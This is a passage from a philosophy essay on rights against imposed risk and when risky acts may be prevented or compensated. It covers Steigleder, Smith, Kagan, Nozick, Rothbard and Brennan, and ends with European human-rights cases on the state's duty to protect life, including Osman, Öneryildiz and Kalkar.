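Steigleder objects that many pedestrians and cyclists never drive, so they bear the risks of traffic without imposing the same ones. Hansson's broader version also counts other kinds of risk that they impose. For example, a pedestrian's old gas stove might endanger a driver who lives upstairs. But Steigleder is surely right that it is hard to tell whether all these risks add up to the same total, because someone would have to compare, for each pair of people, everything that either might do to the other.

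The reservoir also passes Hansson's test too easily. A resident who drives might well impose as large a risk on the reservoir's engineer as the reservoir imposes on her. Their individual risks would then balance, even though only the reservoir could kill the whole town.

### What agents need in order to act

Steigleder prefers to qualify the right itself. Drawing on Kant and the philosopher Alan Gewirth, he argues that people have equal rights to what they need to lead a self-determined life, including both safety from others and freedom to act. A right against all risks would give the people at risk priority over the people acting, although everyone is in each position at some time.

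He therefore divides risks into two groups. An *F-risk*, or risk to freedom, is one that people may generally impose, because a ban would restrict them too much. All other risks are *W-risks*, or risks to well-being, which people may not impose without a special justification.

Some risks belong to the first group because the possible harm is slight or someone can make up for it. A woman may drink coffee while reading a borrowed book if she is careful and could replace it. She may not if the book is irreplaceable, such as a first edition with a dedication to the owner's grandfather. Others belong there because the agent can control them, even though the harm would be grave. Steigleder's example is a driver who follows the rules and pays attention. If he stops paying attention, he imposes a W-risk.

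Making toast and using a gas stove fit the second description, provided that people look after their appliances. Low-risk roulette does not, because nothing Shooter does affects where the bullet is. Her lack of control explains why 100,000 revolvers don't help her. It also explains the case of the man who plays for toast, since he has no more control than she does. Control explains these cases better than intention does.

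W-risks can be permissible if the people affected consent, if the act protects more important rights, or if the risks are part of a practice that protects everyone's rights better than the alternatives. For example, criminal courts will sometimes convict innocent people, but everyone would be less safe without courts. Steigleder adds that society should act as an insurer for people harmed by such practices.

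The weak point is the idea of control, since attentive drivers do sometimes kill people. Steigleder requires the agent to be "sufficiently certain" that no harm will occur, but gives no numerical threshold. He says a theory can offer limits and margins here, but not a list of criteria that settles every case. That is reasonable, but disagreements about new technologies, which nobody has long experience of controlling, fall within those margins.

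Steigleder handles accumulated risks better than the other theorists do. The exhaust from one car has no relevant effect on anyone's health, but the exhaust from many cars does. No single driver imposes this larger risk or could remove it by staying at home. He concludes that only general regulation can deal with such risks. He also counts any risk that could affect a great many people as a W-risk, even if it appears controllable. The reservoir would therefore need a special justification, which the need for safe water might well provide.

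### Normalcy in place of probability

The answers so far mostly measure risk by probability. Martin Smith suggests that a right against risk depends instead on how *abnormal* it would be for the act to cause harm. In his sense, an outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation.

If a neighbour's toast led to a death, people would ask how it could have happened. Perhaps the wiring was faulty, something flammable stood nearby, and she had gone out. If Shooter's game killed Target, nobody would need such an explanation, even if there had been 100,000 revolvers, because the bullet had to be somewhere. Similarly, any particular set of winning lottery numbers is very improbable, but none needs more explanation than another.

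Smith makes this more precise by ranking possible situations by how normal they are, with the most normal at zero and less normal ones higher. The abnormality of a harm is the rank of the most normal situations in which the act causes it, minus the rank of the most normal situations in which the act takes place. Target's death has an abnormality of zero, because it happens in some of the most normal situations in which Shooter plays. A fatal toaster fire might have an abnormality of seven. On Smith's version of the High-Risk Thesis, an act infringes someone's right if the abnormality of the harm to her is below a certain level.

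Smith accepts that adding revolvers makes the game less risky in the usual sense. But he thinks "risk" has a second legitimate meaning, which explains why low-risk roulette is never like making toast. He gives a tentative reason for basing the right on this second meaning. If a harm needs special explanation, it depends partly on circumstances outside the agent's control, so she isn't fully responsible for it. Shooter, however, would be fully responsible for Target's death no matter how many revolvers there were.

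The proposal also handles one version of the river case. If any given person downstream might drink a harmful amount in the ordinary course of things, the man who dumps the chemical infringes a million rights. He cannot avoid infringing rights by spreading the risk across many people, because if it would be normal for *somebody* to be harmed, there must be some particular person for whom it would be normal.

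But if a high fence and heavy penalties keep people away from the water, any injury would need explaining, and using the river may infringe nobody's right. Smith notes that in a large enough population, the chance that somebody gets hurt would still be above 60%. On his theory, using the river can then be preferable to using the pond. He accepts this, and replies that anyone who thinks the river is always worse should look for the reason outside individual rights.

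The 100 acts raise a similar difficulty. If each injury would need a special explanation, so would any injury from the series, even though the series has a 60% chance of causing one. Normalcy therefore treats the acts and the series consistently, but only by disregarding how dangerous the series is. Smith mentions that one could accept both a right against high probabilities of harm and a right against normal harms. That would protect the victim of the 100 acts but bring back the unstable threshold.

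Smith doesn't include severity in his definition. If a device has a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing one person, settled by a random draw, the death would have zero abnormality, the same as a loss in ordinary roulette. The failure of a well-built reservoir would be highly abnormal, so the reservoir may infringe no rights. A defender of the definition could require worse harms to be more abnormal before ruling out a rights infringement. Smith's ranking of outcomes by abnormality would allow this, though he doesn't propose it.

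### Small chances of very large harms

An experiment with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected death toll of eight. If all deaths count equally, expected utility theory ranks the experiment as worse than killing seven people for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that this method may give implausible weight to tiny probabilities of astronomically bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

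A fixed threshold has the opposite problem. The experiment exposes each person to a thousandth of the one-in-a-million risk that McCarthy's Sunday driver imposes on Jones, so any threshold low enough to forbid the experiment would also forbid the drive. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes a strategy of ignoring sufficiently small chances of violating a duty, which would give absolutists workable guidance. Here, that would presumably mean ignoring the experiment's risk.

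The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as the harm gets worse. Shelly Kagan thinks a sliding threshold is a rights theorist's only solution to the paralysis problem. If the threshold falls in exact proportion to the size of the harm, the right becomes a calculation of expected harm. If death counts as 600 units, as before, and a broken arm as 6, a right with thresholds of 1 in 10,000 for death and 1 in 100 for the arm forbids any expected harm above 0.06 units.

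But Kagan points out that the threshold need not slide in this way. Suppose the threshold is 1% for a broken arm and 1 in a million for death. Someone may then expose a stranger to a 0.9% chance of a broken arm, an expected harm of 0.054 units, but not to a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, an expected harm of 0.006 units. The right permits the larger expected harm and forbids the smaller one because it protects most strictly against death.

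Tenenbaum would still classify this as a multiplicative theory, because someone could represent it as a function of probability and seriousness. He is right about the mathematics, but an expected-value sum also adds together the harms to different people and lets benefits to some cancel harms to others. A sliding threshold depends only on the risk to one person, so slight convenience for a million people doesn't change it. The severity of a harm can therefore lower the threshold without turning the right into an expected-value sum.

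The number of victims is harder to account for. The experiment can do no worse to any one person than kill her, which a careless driver can also do. Under a threshold that depends on the harm to each individual, the experiment therefore counts much like any other one-in-a-billion risk of death. To treat it more strictly, one has to count people, either by giving rights to groups, as McKerlie suggested, or by putting catastrophic risks in a separate class, as Steigleder does. Steigleder thinks that governments should err on the side of acting too forcefully against such risks, unless their measures carry catastrophic risks themselves. His approach seems better because it does not require a group to have a right that none of its members has.

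A sliding threshold doesn't stop permitted risks from adding up either. A limit on the total risk a person bears from others, rather than on each act, would protect the victim of the 100 acts, even if 100 different people performed them. But if each person adds 0.9% and the limit is 10%, no one exceeds it alone, and it would be arbitrary to blame only the twelfth to act. Somebody would have to divide the permitted total among them in advance and stop those who took more than their share.

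## Whether a risky act may be stopped before anyone is wronged

Dividing up a permitted total of risk achieves nothing unless someone is permitted to stop people who exceed their share, even though most of them would never have hurt anyone. A *preventive restriction* is a rule or use of force that stops an act because of the harm it might cause. People who agree about why Shooter's game was wrong can still disagree about when preventive restrictions are justified.

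An actualist can support stopping some risky acts in advance, as she could support the bystander who takes Shooter's gun. But if the preventer succeeds, nobody may ever learn whether there would have been a killing to prevent. On the ex ante view, the preventer can at least be sure that the act will infringe a right if it goes ahead, but she still needs to know how much force that infringement justifies. If it is as slight as a driver's infringement against everyone he passes, it presumably justifies none. Contractualists have to consider the objections of the person she restrains as well as those of the person she protects.

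### Ten actors and one expected death

Suppose ten people are each about to do something that has a 10% chance of killing a stranger. Each endangers a different stranger, and the risks are independent. On average, stopping all ten prevents one death and restrains nine people who would have harmed nobody. But there is about a 35% chance that none of the ten would have killed anyone, a 39% chance that exactly one would have, and a 26% chance that two or more would have.

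The lower the risk, the more people must be restrained to prevent one expected death. If each act has a probability *p* of killing someone, that number is 1/*p*, which is a hundred people at 1% and a million at one in a million. If a death counts as 600 units, as before, stopping the ten does more good than harm only if each of them loses less than 60 units.

A consequentialist could stop there, but a rights theorist also has to say whether the restraint wrongs the nine. This is hardest for the actualist, because on her view the nine were not going to infringe anyone's right against harm, while the force used against them is certain. Restraining them therefore seems to infringe nine people's rights in order to prevent one expected infringement. She can reply that these infringements are permissible, like taking the absent owner's drug to save a life. But the man who takes the drug owes compensation,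 so whoever restrains the nine would owe them something too.

She could instead follow Thomson and say that all ten act wrongly, and that nobody has a right to act wrongly without interference. But the second claim is too broad, since it would permit force against rudeness.

On the ex ante view, the nine are no different from the tenth. Each of the ten imposes a 10% risk of death on a stranger and violates the stranger's right if nothing justifies that risk. In that case, proportionate restraint wrongs none of them. If one of them has a strong enough justification, such as getting an injured passenger to hospital, stopping him may wrong him whether or not he would have killed anyone.

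Ex ante contractualists compare each stranger's expected loss of 60 units with the burden on each person restrained. They would allow delaying the ten actors for an afternoon, but not imprisoning them for ten years if that burden exceeds 60 units. Ex post contractualists who discount a complaint by the chance that anyone will have it would instead use 0.65 × 600, or about 391 units. They could therefore allow much harsher restraint, and the limit would rise further with twenty actors, even though no individual would be more dangerous. This seems hard to justify to a person who faces harsher treatment only because other people are dangerous too.

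### Why Nozick would not let people simply pay for harm

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines a society without a government, where most people hire a company to protect them but a few "independents" enforce their own rights. An independent might punish one of the company's clients by mistake, and perhaps kill him. Nozick asks, "Must one wait to act until afterwards?" He thinks the company may step in once a mistake is probable enough, even if it isn't certain.

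In "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk", Nozick treats rights as a boundary around each person and asks why a society should forbid others to cross it if they compensate the victim. Full compensation, in his sense, leaves the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened.

One of his answers concerns fairness. Suppose a builder would pay up to $500 to drive a digger across his neighbour's garden, and the neighbour would accept $100. If the builder may go ahead and pay full compensation, the neighbour gets $100 and the builder keeps $400 of benefit. If the builder needed permission, the neighbour could bargain for a share of that $400.

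His other main answer is that people fear some harms even when they know they would be compensated. Someone who hears that a man slipped, broke his arm and won $2,000 in damages might think him lucky. But if a stranger told her he might break her arm next month and would pay her $2,000 if he did, she would spend the month afraid. The attacker could compensate his victim for this fear, but nobody would compensate the people who were afraid but never attacked. By contrast, few people would be frightened to learn that someone might borrow their car next month and pay for the inconvenience.

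This argument covers the roulette case, even though Target felt no fear. Nozick imagines attackers who compensate their victims immediately and bribe them to keep quiet. People would still be afraid because they would know that the system allowed such attacks. Similarly, if a society permitted secret roulette, anyone with a housemate would have reason to be afraid of going to sleep. The fear that people would feel without a ban can therefore justify one, even if a particular act frightens no one.

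The argument depends on what people happen to fear. Nozick concedes that people who grew up among random attacks might learn to tolerate them, in which case fear would not be a deep explanation of why attacks should be forbidden. A small chance of harm may also frighten no one.

Many acts that each carry a small risk might together frighten people, even if stopping any one of them would make no difference. Nozick thinks it would be too strict to ban them all, but in a society without a government nobody has the authority to decide which may continue. On his theory, a group has only the rights its members bring to it, and no member has a right to decide how much risk other people may create. If the others agreed to limit their risky acts, each person would gain by staying out of the agreement and continuing to take risks while the others held back.

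He also rejects a ban on every boundary crossing without prior consent. People would live in fear of punishment for accidents, and often nobody can get the victim's consent beforehand because nobody knows who the victim will be. A cutoff based on expected harm doesn't help him either. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so a cutoff set at the smallest harm that violates a right would be close to zero.

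That leaves a society three options. It can forbid a risky act outright, permit it if the agent compensates anyone he harms, or permit it if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk. Nozick regards the third as the fairest but thinks that calculating and making so many payments would be enormously expensive.

He also considers Charles Fried's (not Barbara Fried's) proposal that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death. Like Hansson's exchange of risks, this gives most people something in return for the danger they face. But a child killed by a driver dies before she can use her own permission to drive.

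### Compensating the people who are stopped

Nozick applies his argument to a driver with epilepsy, who might have a seizure at the wheel but might also never hurt anyone by driving. Like the ten actors, he may be harmless, but nobody can tell. Nozick asks "why should he bear the full burden of our inability?" In a society that depends on cars, a driving ban puts him at a serious disadvantage, and taxis and chauffeurs cost money.

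Nozick proposes a Principle of Compensation, under which people who forbid a risky activity for their own security must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. He means it to cover activities that are important in most people's lives but especially dangerous when certain people do them. He does not think that someone who stops a stranger from playing Russian roulette on her owes the stranger anything, or that people who live near a factory must pay its owner for giving up an unusually dangerous process.

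It is hard to say which activities these are, because playing Russian roulette on others is also a way of having fun, and using the dangerous process is also a way of earning a living. Nozick therefore asks whether a ban leaves someone disadvantaged compared with the normal situation. A manufacturer who loses his most profitable method but still has other good ones is worse off without being disadvantaged in this sense. Nozick even allows that if a man could enjoy himself only by playing Russian roulette on others, with a gun of 100,000 chambers, he should perhaps be compensated for a ban.

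In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Handfield notes that Nozick admits he has no theory of disadvantage, although much of his argument depends on one. Handfield infers that the standard must be objective, because when the protection company stops an independent who loves hunting down wrongdoers, Nozick counts only his loss of protection and not his loss of a great pleasure. By the same standard, a sincere roulette player is worse off under a ban but not disadvantaged in this sense. A cynical player, who threatens to play only so that people will pay him to stop, gets no compensation however disadvantage is defined.

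Nozick argues that people may have a right to forbid a risky activity on the condition that they compensate those they stop. He is answering the objection that people either have a right to forbid the activity and owe nothing for doing so, or have no such right and should leave it alone. His answer seems correct, and it explains how stopping the epileptic driver can be permissible without making him bear the whole burden of everyone else's safety.

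The principle also helps show which restrictions are worthwhile. Suppose each of the ten actors loses 30 units when restrained, and the whole loss counts as disadvantage. The people protected gain 600 expected units and owe 300, so they still benefit after paying. If each actor lost 80 units, the people protected would owe 800, and Nozick would expect them to drop the ban. All ten actors receive the money, even if some would have killed someone, because nobody can identify which ones would have.

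Nozick needed the principle for his account of how a state could arise. The protection company forbids the independents to enforce their own rights, so it has to compensate them by protecting them as well, which makes it resemble a state. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this attempt fails at every step. But one can accept that the epileptic driver deserves compensation without accepting Nozick's account of the state.

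### What a preventer has to know

An actualist might find a different part of Nozick's theory more useful. Nozick imagines an independent who decides whom to punish by reading tea leaves and happens to punish a guilty man. On one description of the case, the independent does not violate the guilty man's rights but still acts impermissibly, because he was in no position to know that the man deserved punishment. If an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition holds, a person who does not know that the condition holds may not perform the act.

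Under this principle, Shooter acts wrongly even if Target has no right against risk. Unless the chamber was empty, firing at Target would violate her right not to be killed, and Shooter did not know it was empty. Nozick is unsure whether this is the correct focus, and leaves open that people may also have a right against unreliable procedures.

The principle forbids far too much if it is applied strictly. A careful driver does not know that he will get home without hitting anyone, so the paralysis problem returns.

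The principle also applies to the preventer. Locking up one of the ten actors would violate his rights unless he was about to kill someone, and nobody knows that he was. Nozick's weaker version requires people to check the condition from the best position they could feasibly be in. That doesn't help here, because no investigation by the preventer would change the 10% chance.

To justify stopping a risky act, an actualist needs a condition that she can verify before the act. On the ex ante view, a person loses some of his protection against force by imposing a serious and unjustified risk. An actualist could adopt the same condition while denying that risk infringes a right, and in practice she would restrain the same people as a defender of the ex ante view. But she would then have to explain why imposing a risk matters so much if it infringes nobody's right.

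### Dangers that depend on a further decision

Even a serious risk may not justify stopping someone who would have to make another wrong decision before anyone was hurt. Nozick takes this idea from the ethics of war. On the usual view, a country may attack a neighbour that is about to invade or has announced that it will invade once its army is ready, but not one that is merely growing stronger and might well invade one day.

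Nozick argues that the higher probability of an announced invasion does not explain the difference, because the difference remains when the probabilities are equal. Suppose experts estimate that a growing power has a 5% chance of invading within ten years. Another country is committed to using a new device next week that has a 5% chance of conquering its neighbour and will otherwise do nothing. The neighbour may act against the device but not against the growing power.

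Nozick concludes that the two cases differ in whether the danger is already beyond the agent's control. Once the device's countdown has begun, the harm can occur without any further decision, whereas the growing power would still have to decide to invade. He suggests that people may not forbid an act merely because it makes the agent more likely to do wrong later, unless the act is part of a plan to do wrong.

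This principle limits how early others may intervene in a chain of acts like Hurd's, which runs from buying a revolver to playing Russian roulette. Under it, nobody may stop an ordinary customer in a gun shop, because he would still have to decide to play.

It also sets a clear point at which prevention may begin. Suppose a company is building the reservoir with the one-in-a-million fault, and filling it would be an unjustified risk. The town may stop the company from filling the reservoir but not from building it, unless the company is already committed to filling it.

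If the town waits, it might be unable to stop the company later. Nozick discusses this objection in the case of a rival protection company, which could become too powerful to resist before it did anything wrong. He says that it is "not absurd" to require others to wait if the early stages are innocent, even though waiting leaves them weaker. That is plausible when the later wrong would be limited and someone could remedy it, but much less plausible when the later decision would be easy to make and impossible to reverse, because the people at risk would then have to rely entirely on the good behaviour of someone they could no longer stop.

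### Libertarians who require an invasion

Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist, would allow much less prevention than Nozick. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), he argues that the law should forbid only physical invasions of a person or his property. He thinks "harm" is too vague a standard. If Bob wins the affections of a woman whom Jim was about to marry, he harms Jim, and a firm that sells a better razor blade harms its competitors, but nobody should use force to stop either.

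Rothbard allows people to use force before they are harmed, once someone has begun an overt act that threatens an imminent attack. Pointing a gun at a person qualifies, but frowning at him from across the street does not. Rothbard endorses a test from the legal theorist Randy Barnett, which requires that the person specifically intend to commit a crime and that the act tend substantially towards accomplishing it. An act that is merely "risky" does not meet this test.

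This test works well for gunmen but badly for careless people. A bystander may take Shooter's revolver as soon as she points it, unless a player who only wants a thrill lacks the intent Barnett requires. But the driver who reads his phone at a red light intends no crime, so nobody may stop him until he hits someone.

Pollution raises the same problem. According to Econlib, Rothbard lets victims obtain an injunction, a court order to stop the pollution, but puts the burden of proof on them. If they cannot see or smell the pollutant, they must prove that it actually harms them. Victims could then get an injunction against radiation only after it had begun to injure people, which may be years after the exposure.

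The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, who is sympathetic to libertarianism, objects that a principle against aggression gives no way to judge which risks are permissible. If risking an invasion of someone's person or property counts as aggression, the principle forbids flying a plane over a town. If it does not, every risk is permissible until somebody gets hurt. The principle leaves out the factors most people use to judge a risk: how likely and how serious the harm is, how valuable the activity is, and what a safer alternative would cost.

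Rothbard's requirement that a threat be imminent puts him between Zwolinski's two extremes. But imminence concerns how soon an attack will come, and a distant danger can be much greater than an immediate one. The test would let us stop a man who raises his hand to slap someone but not a company that is about to fill a dangerous reservoir. Zwolinski's objection therefore still applies to the cases where the size of the risk matters most.

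Jason Brennan, another philosopher with libertarian views, goes further than Nozick and defends compulsory vaccination. He argues that people have an enforceable duty not to take part in collectively imposing unjust harm, or an unjust risk of it, on others. An unvaccinated person may add very little to the danger by himself, but he joins a group that imposes a serious one. The state may therefore require vaccination to protect the people he endangers, without claiming that he must serve the common good.

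This argument avoids Nozick's problem of choosing who may continue, because it applies to everyone who contributes. But its defenders must explain why drivers may keep taking part in a practice that kills people. The natural answer is that giving up driving would be a large sacrifice, while getting vaccinated is usually a small burden and benefits the person vaccinated.

The example of the ten actors shows how much the justification for intervening depends on that burden being small. Suppose that each unvaccinated person has a one-in-100,000 chance of passing on a fatal infection. Preventing one expected death then means vaccinating 100,000 people, of whom 99,999 would have killed nobody. If death counts as 600 units of harm, the net burden of vaccination on each person must be less than 0.006 units. A safe vaccine that protects its recipient can meet this condition, but a long quarantine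 for the same people could not.

### How far self-defence supports prevention

Almost everyone accepts some preventive force in self-defence. A person may defend herself before an attacker has hurt her, and she has to rely on her evidence about what the attacker will do. Defensive force must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would work, and proportionate to the threat. On many accounts, the attack must also be imminent.

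*Courvoisier v. Raymond* (1896) illustrates what happens when the evidence is misleading. A mob was threatening a storekeeper when a plainclothes policeman came over to help him. The storekeeper took him for a rioter and shot him. The jury found for the policeman, but an appeal court reversed the decision, holding that the storekeeper had acted reasonably.

Rothbard thinks the jury was right. He argues that the policeman would have been entitled to shoot the storekeeper first to save himself, so the storekeeper was the aggressor, however sincere his mistake.

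A view between the court's and Rothbard's is also possible. The storekeeper's evidence could make it permissible for him to shoot, but he could still owe the policeman compensation, as the man who takes the drug owes its owner. This protects people who have to decide quickly without leaving the innocent victims of their mistakes uncompensated.

The same solution is harder to apply to the ten actors. The policeman could prove afterwards that he had threatened nobody, but an actor who was stopped usually cannot show that his act would have been harmless. Whoever stops them must therefore compensate all ten or none. If they were imposing unjustified risks for fun, paying none seems fair. If the activity was important to them and they were not at fault, Nozick's principle supports paying all ten.

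Proportionality also becomes more complicated when the threat is only probable. Nozick proposes an upper limit on defensive harm of

*f*(*H*) + *r* × *H*

where *H* is the harm threatened, *f*(*H*) is at least as large as *H*, and *r* is the attacker's responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1. The second part comes out of the punishment he deserves, so any of it that the defender uses reduces his later sentence.

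If *H* is the expected harm, each of the ten actors threatens 60 units. A defender may then inflict at least 60 units on an actor who is not responsible for the danger, and at least 120 on one who is fully responsible. Killing a fully responsible actor would inflict 600 units, which is permissible only if *f*(*H*) is at least nine times *H*. In ordinary roulette the expected harm is 100 units, so killing Shooter is permissible only if *f*(*H*) is at least five times *H*. Smith's view that a bystander could perhaps use even extreme force against Shooter therefore requires a limit that strongly favours the victim. Such a limit seems right when someone imposes a risk for fun, but it is harsh on an epileptic driver who needs to get to work.

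The imminence requirement is best understood as a guide to the other conditions. When an attack is still far off, the victim can often escape or call the police, and the attacker may change his mind. Waiting usually makes it clearer whether force is necessary.

Sometimes, though, waiting makes defence impossible. Suppose a kidnapper tells his prisoner on Monday that he will kill her on Friday, and her only chance to overpower him is on Tuesday, while he is asleep. It would be absurd to require her to wait until Friday. Nozick can agree, because the kidnapper has already committed himself to the killing.

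The reservoir case has similar timing, although nobody intends harm. If the fault would release a poison without taste or smell, everyone might drink it before anyone fell ill. The last chance to protect the town would come before the company filled the reservoir, when the harm was neither imminent nor likely. In both cases, the important question is whether a later intervention would still work.

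This doesn't permit people to use unlimited force at the last opportunity. Earlier intervention generally relies on weaker evidence and restrains more people who would have done no harm, so it should also be milder. An inspection or a short delay is easier to justify than demolishing the reservoir. It may also reveal whether the fault exists, and if it doesn't, the company can resume.

### Paying for a risk in advance

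Prevention would be less important if people could compensate for the risks they imposed by paying for them. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend McCarthy's theory that people are liable for imposing a risk, not only for causing harm. Besides the Natural Lottery Rule, McCarthy describes a Direct Payment rule, under which whoever imposes a risk pays its expected cost to the person exposed, whether or not harm results.

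The case for paying in advance is strongest when the harm is death. In McCarthy's example, scientists accidentally expose Jones, a hospital visitor, to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If she develops the disease, no sum is likely to make up for dying early. But before the accident, she might have accepted the small risk for a reasonable payment. If the scientists pay her that amount immediately, she can spend it whether or not she falls ill.

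Liability for risk also helps when nobody can trace the cause of a harm. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of developing a cancer, and a company's carelessness raises that chance to 15%. About 150 of them will fall ill, around 50 because of the company, but none of the 150 can prove that she is one of the 50. Another of McCarthy's rules, Risk Proportionality, would require the company to pay each of the 150 a third of her loss.

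Handfield and Pisciotta add a Hybrid rule, which charges people for the risks they impose but gives the money to those who suffer harm. In their example, ten drivers each impose on every other driver a 5% risk of an injury costing $200. Each driver is liable for nine payments of $10, for a total of $900. On average, 4.5 injuries will occur, which also cost $900. The scheme works because the number of injuries will usually be fairly close to the average. It would fail for a correlated risk, because the fund would owe nothing in most years and more than it could pay in the year of the disaster.

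The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein objects that a theory of liability for risk cannot explain why only careless people should have to pay. Handfield and Pisciotta reply that one can define imposing a risk as failing to take the care one owes others, so that a careful driver counts as imposing none. They admit that this is something of a legal fiction. Adopting this definition answers Ripstein's objection but means abandoning the broad Risk Thesis.

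A company can sometimes afford to compensate people for a risk in advance but not for the harm afterwards. If each of the million residents would accept $10 for bearing the reservoir's one-in-a-million risk of death, the company could pay them all for $10 million. At the same rate, each death would count as a loss of $10 million, and poisoning the whole town as a loss of $10 trillion. The company could not pay this, and none of the victims would be alive to receive it.

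But the $10 figure is correct only if the probability estimate is correct. If the real risk is one in a thousand, each resident should have received at least $10,000, and the company should have paid $10 billion. Nobody can correct the mistake once the residents are dead. Estimates of the risk from an unfamiliar technology might well be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so a payment in advance may compensate people for only a small fraction of the danger they face.

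A larger risk of death may also have no acceptable price. Many people would take $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of dying, but few would accept any sum for a one-in-six chance. The price per unit of risk rises as the risk grows, partly because money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. Even paying a fair price does not amount to getting permission, because if a rich man left a generous payment on Target's bedside table before playing Russian roulette on her, she could still complain that she had never agreed to it.

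A society could instead let people impose a risk only if they can pay for the harm it might cause. Nozick notes that this rule is already a form of prevention, because it punishes people who lack money or insurance even if they never hurt anyone. He worries that it fits badly with a presumption in favour of liberty, since so many ordinary acts carry some risk. When nobody could pay for the harm, the rule amounts to a ban on the activity. Likewise, he says, a society that permits injuries only with compensation in effect forbids those that no payment can make good.

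That result is reasonable for the reservoir if the town has another safe source of water. The company's losses from a ban are limited. Unlike the residents of a poisoned town, the company would still be there to receive payment, so the residents could compensate it if the ban disadvantaged it in Nozick's sense.

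## Human rights law and AI statutes that act before harm

Governments already stop many dangerous activities before anyone gets hurt, and some courts hold that they have to. In Europe, this duty comes from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the states that have joined the convention, interprets this as requiring a state both to refrain from killing people and to take appropriate steps to protect the lives of those within its jurisdiction.

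The duty to protect life falls on states, whereas a side constraint against killing applies to everyone, including private actors. A gunman cannot excuse a murder by saying that holding back would have been too great a burden. The state's duty affects him only indirectly, through the criminal law that the state must pass and enforce. That duty is also limited by the state's resources, because no police force can guard everybody.

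Human rights law also requires governments to protect people from others, whereas Thomson thinks nobody has a claim to be saved by other people. Someone could therefore have a claim to her government's protection from a dangerous factory even if the owner infringes none of her rights by running it.

### What the police ought to have known

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. The United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher called Paget-Lewis, who became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. According to the family, he photographed the boy, gave him presents and took his name, and there were eight attacks on their home and property in 1987. The police decided to arrest Paget-Lewis that December, but he disappeared. In March 1988 he killed Ahmet's father and wounded Ahmet. The family argued that the police had ignored clear warnings, including three statements by Paget-Lewis that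 he intended to commit a murder.

The court held that a state breaches its duty if the authorities knew, or ought to have known at the time, of "a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual" from someone else's crimes, and failed to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The British government wanted a narrower test that required gross negligence or wilful disregard, but the court thought this too rigid for such a basic right.

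It still had reasons to limit the duty. Human conduct is hard to predict, police resources are finite, and the police must also respect suspects' rights. The last reason matters most for prevention, because if the police had to act on every reported threat, they would have to restrain many people who, like nine of the ten actors in the earlier example, would have harmed nobody.

The judges in *Osman v. United Kingdom* found no violation of Article 2, by seventeen votes to three, because the Osmans could not point to a decisive stage at which the police knew or ought to have known that the family's lives were at real and immediate risk. A psychiatrist had examined Paget-Lewis three times without finding any mental illness, and the education authority had let him return to teaching at another school.

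The test is evidence-relative, since it depends on what the police could have known and not on what Paget-Lewis was going to do. A death alone therefore doesn't show that the state failed in its duty. A death isn't necessary either, since the court considered Ahmet's claim under Article 2 although he survived. But he had been shot, so the case doesn't settle whether a state breaches the duty when it ignores a known threat and the gunman misses.

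The court gave no figure for a "real and immediate" risk. *Failure to remove claims* (2022), an article from the English barristers' chambers Deka Chambers, quotes an appeal judge, Lord Phillips, who called trying to put the threshold into words "a search for a chimera". He thought that *Osman* required a very high degree of risk, well above what is needed when the danger comes from the authorities' own planned actions. So although the duty to protect is not a side constraint, English law has something like one for the state's own acts, because the state needs a stronger justification for creating a danger than for failing to remove one.

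### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

In *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, the European Court of Human Rights extended the duty from *Osman*, which concerned a danger one man posed to one family, to dangerous industries. Since the early 1970s, Istanbul had run a rubbish tip at Ümraniye that did not meet technical standards, and people had built slums beside it. In May 1991, an expert report for a local court warned that decomposing waste could cause a methane explosion and that the tip had nothing to prevent one. In 1992, the district's mayor asked the courts to close the site temporarily, but the city council opposed him. The tip exploded in April 1993, killing nine of the applicant's relatives.

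The Turkish government warned that if Article 2 covered such accidents, merely living near an airport, a nuclear power station or a munitions factory might violate a person's right to life. This is a legal version of the paralysis problem. The court replied that the duty applies to any activity, public or private, in which the right to life may be at stake. Whether the state has breached that duty depends partly on the nature of the danger and how likely it was to materialise. McCarthy answers the paralysis problem in a similar way, but under the court's approach a state that takes reasonable precautions has not infringed any right.

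The court required states to regulate dangerous activities as well as respond to particular threats. The rules must govern how the activity is licensed, set up, operated and supervised, and must oblige the people involved to take practical safety measures. They must also provide a way to identify technical shortcomings and mistakes. The public has a right to information about the risks.

Turkey had safety regulations, but the tip opened and kept operating in breach of them. The court found that officials at several levels knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to people living nearby. A gas-extraction system could have removed the danger without diverting too much public money. Warning the residents alone would not have been enough.

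By "immediate", the court meant that the danger already existed and was growing while the tip stayed as it was. It cannot have meant "about to happen", since almost two years passed between the report and the explosion. This requirement is looser than imminence in self-defence, and more sensible for industrial hazards, because safeguards such as gas-extraction systems have to be installed well before an explosion. The court also no longer required the authorities to know which individuals were in danger, only where those people lived.

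### A nuclear reactor and the remaining risk

The officials at Ümraniye had a specific warning and a cheap remedy. A nuclear reactor is different because some risk remains even after its operator has taken every known precaution. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) had to decide whether the law could allow such a risk.

A farmer who owned land within a mile of a planned fast breeder reactor at Kalkar challenged its first construction permit. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court doubted that this standard was specific enough for a technology that used plutonium, and thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria.

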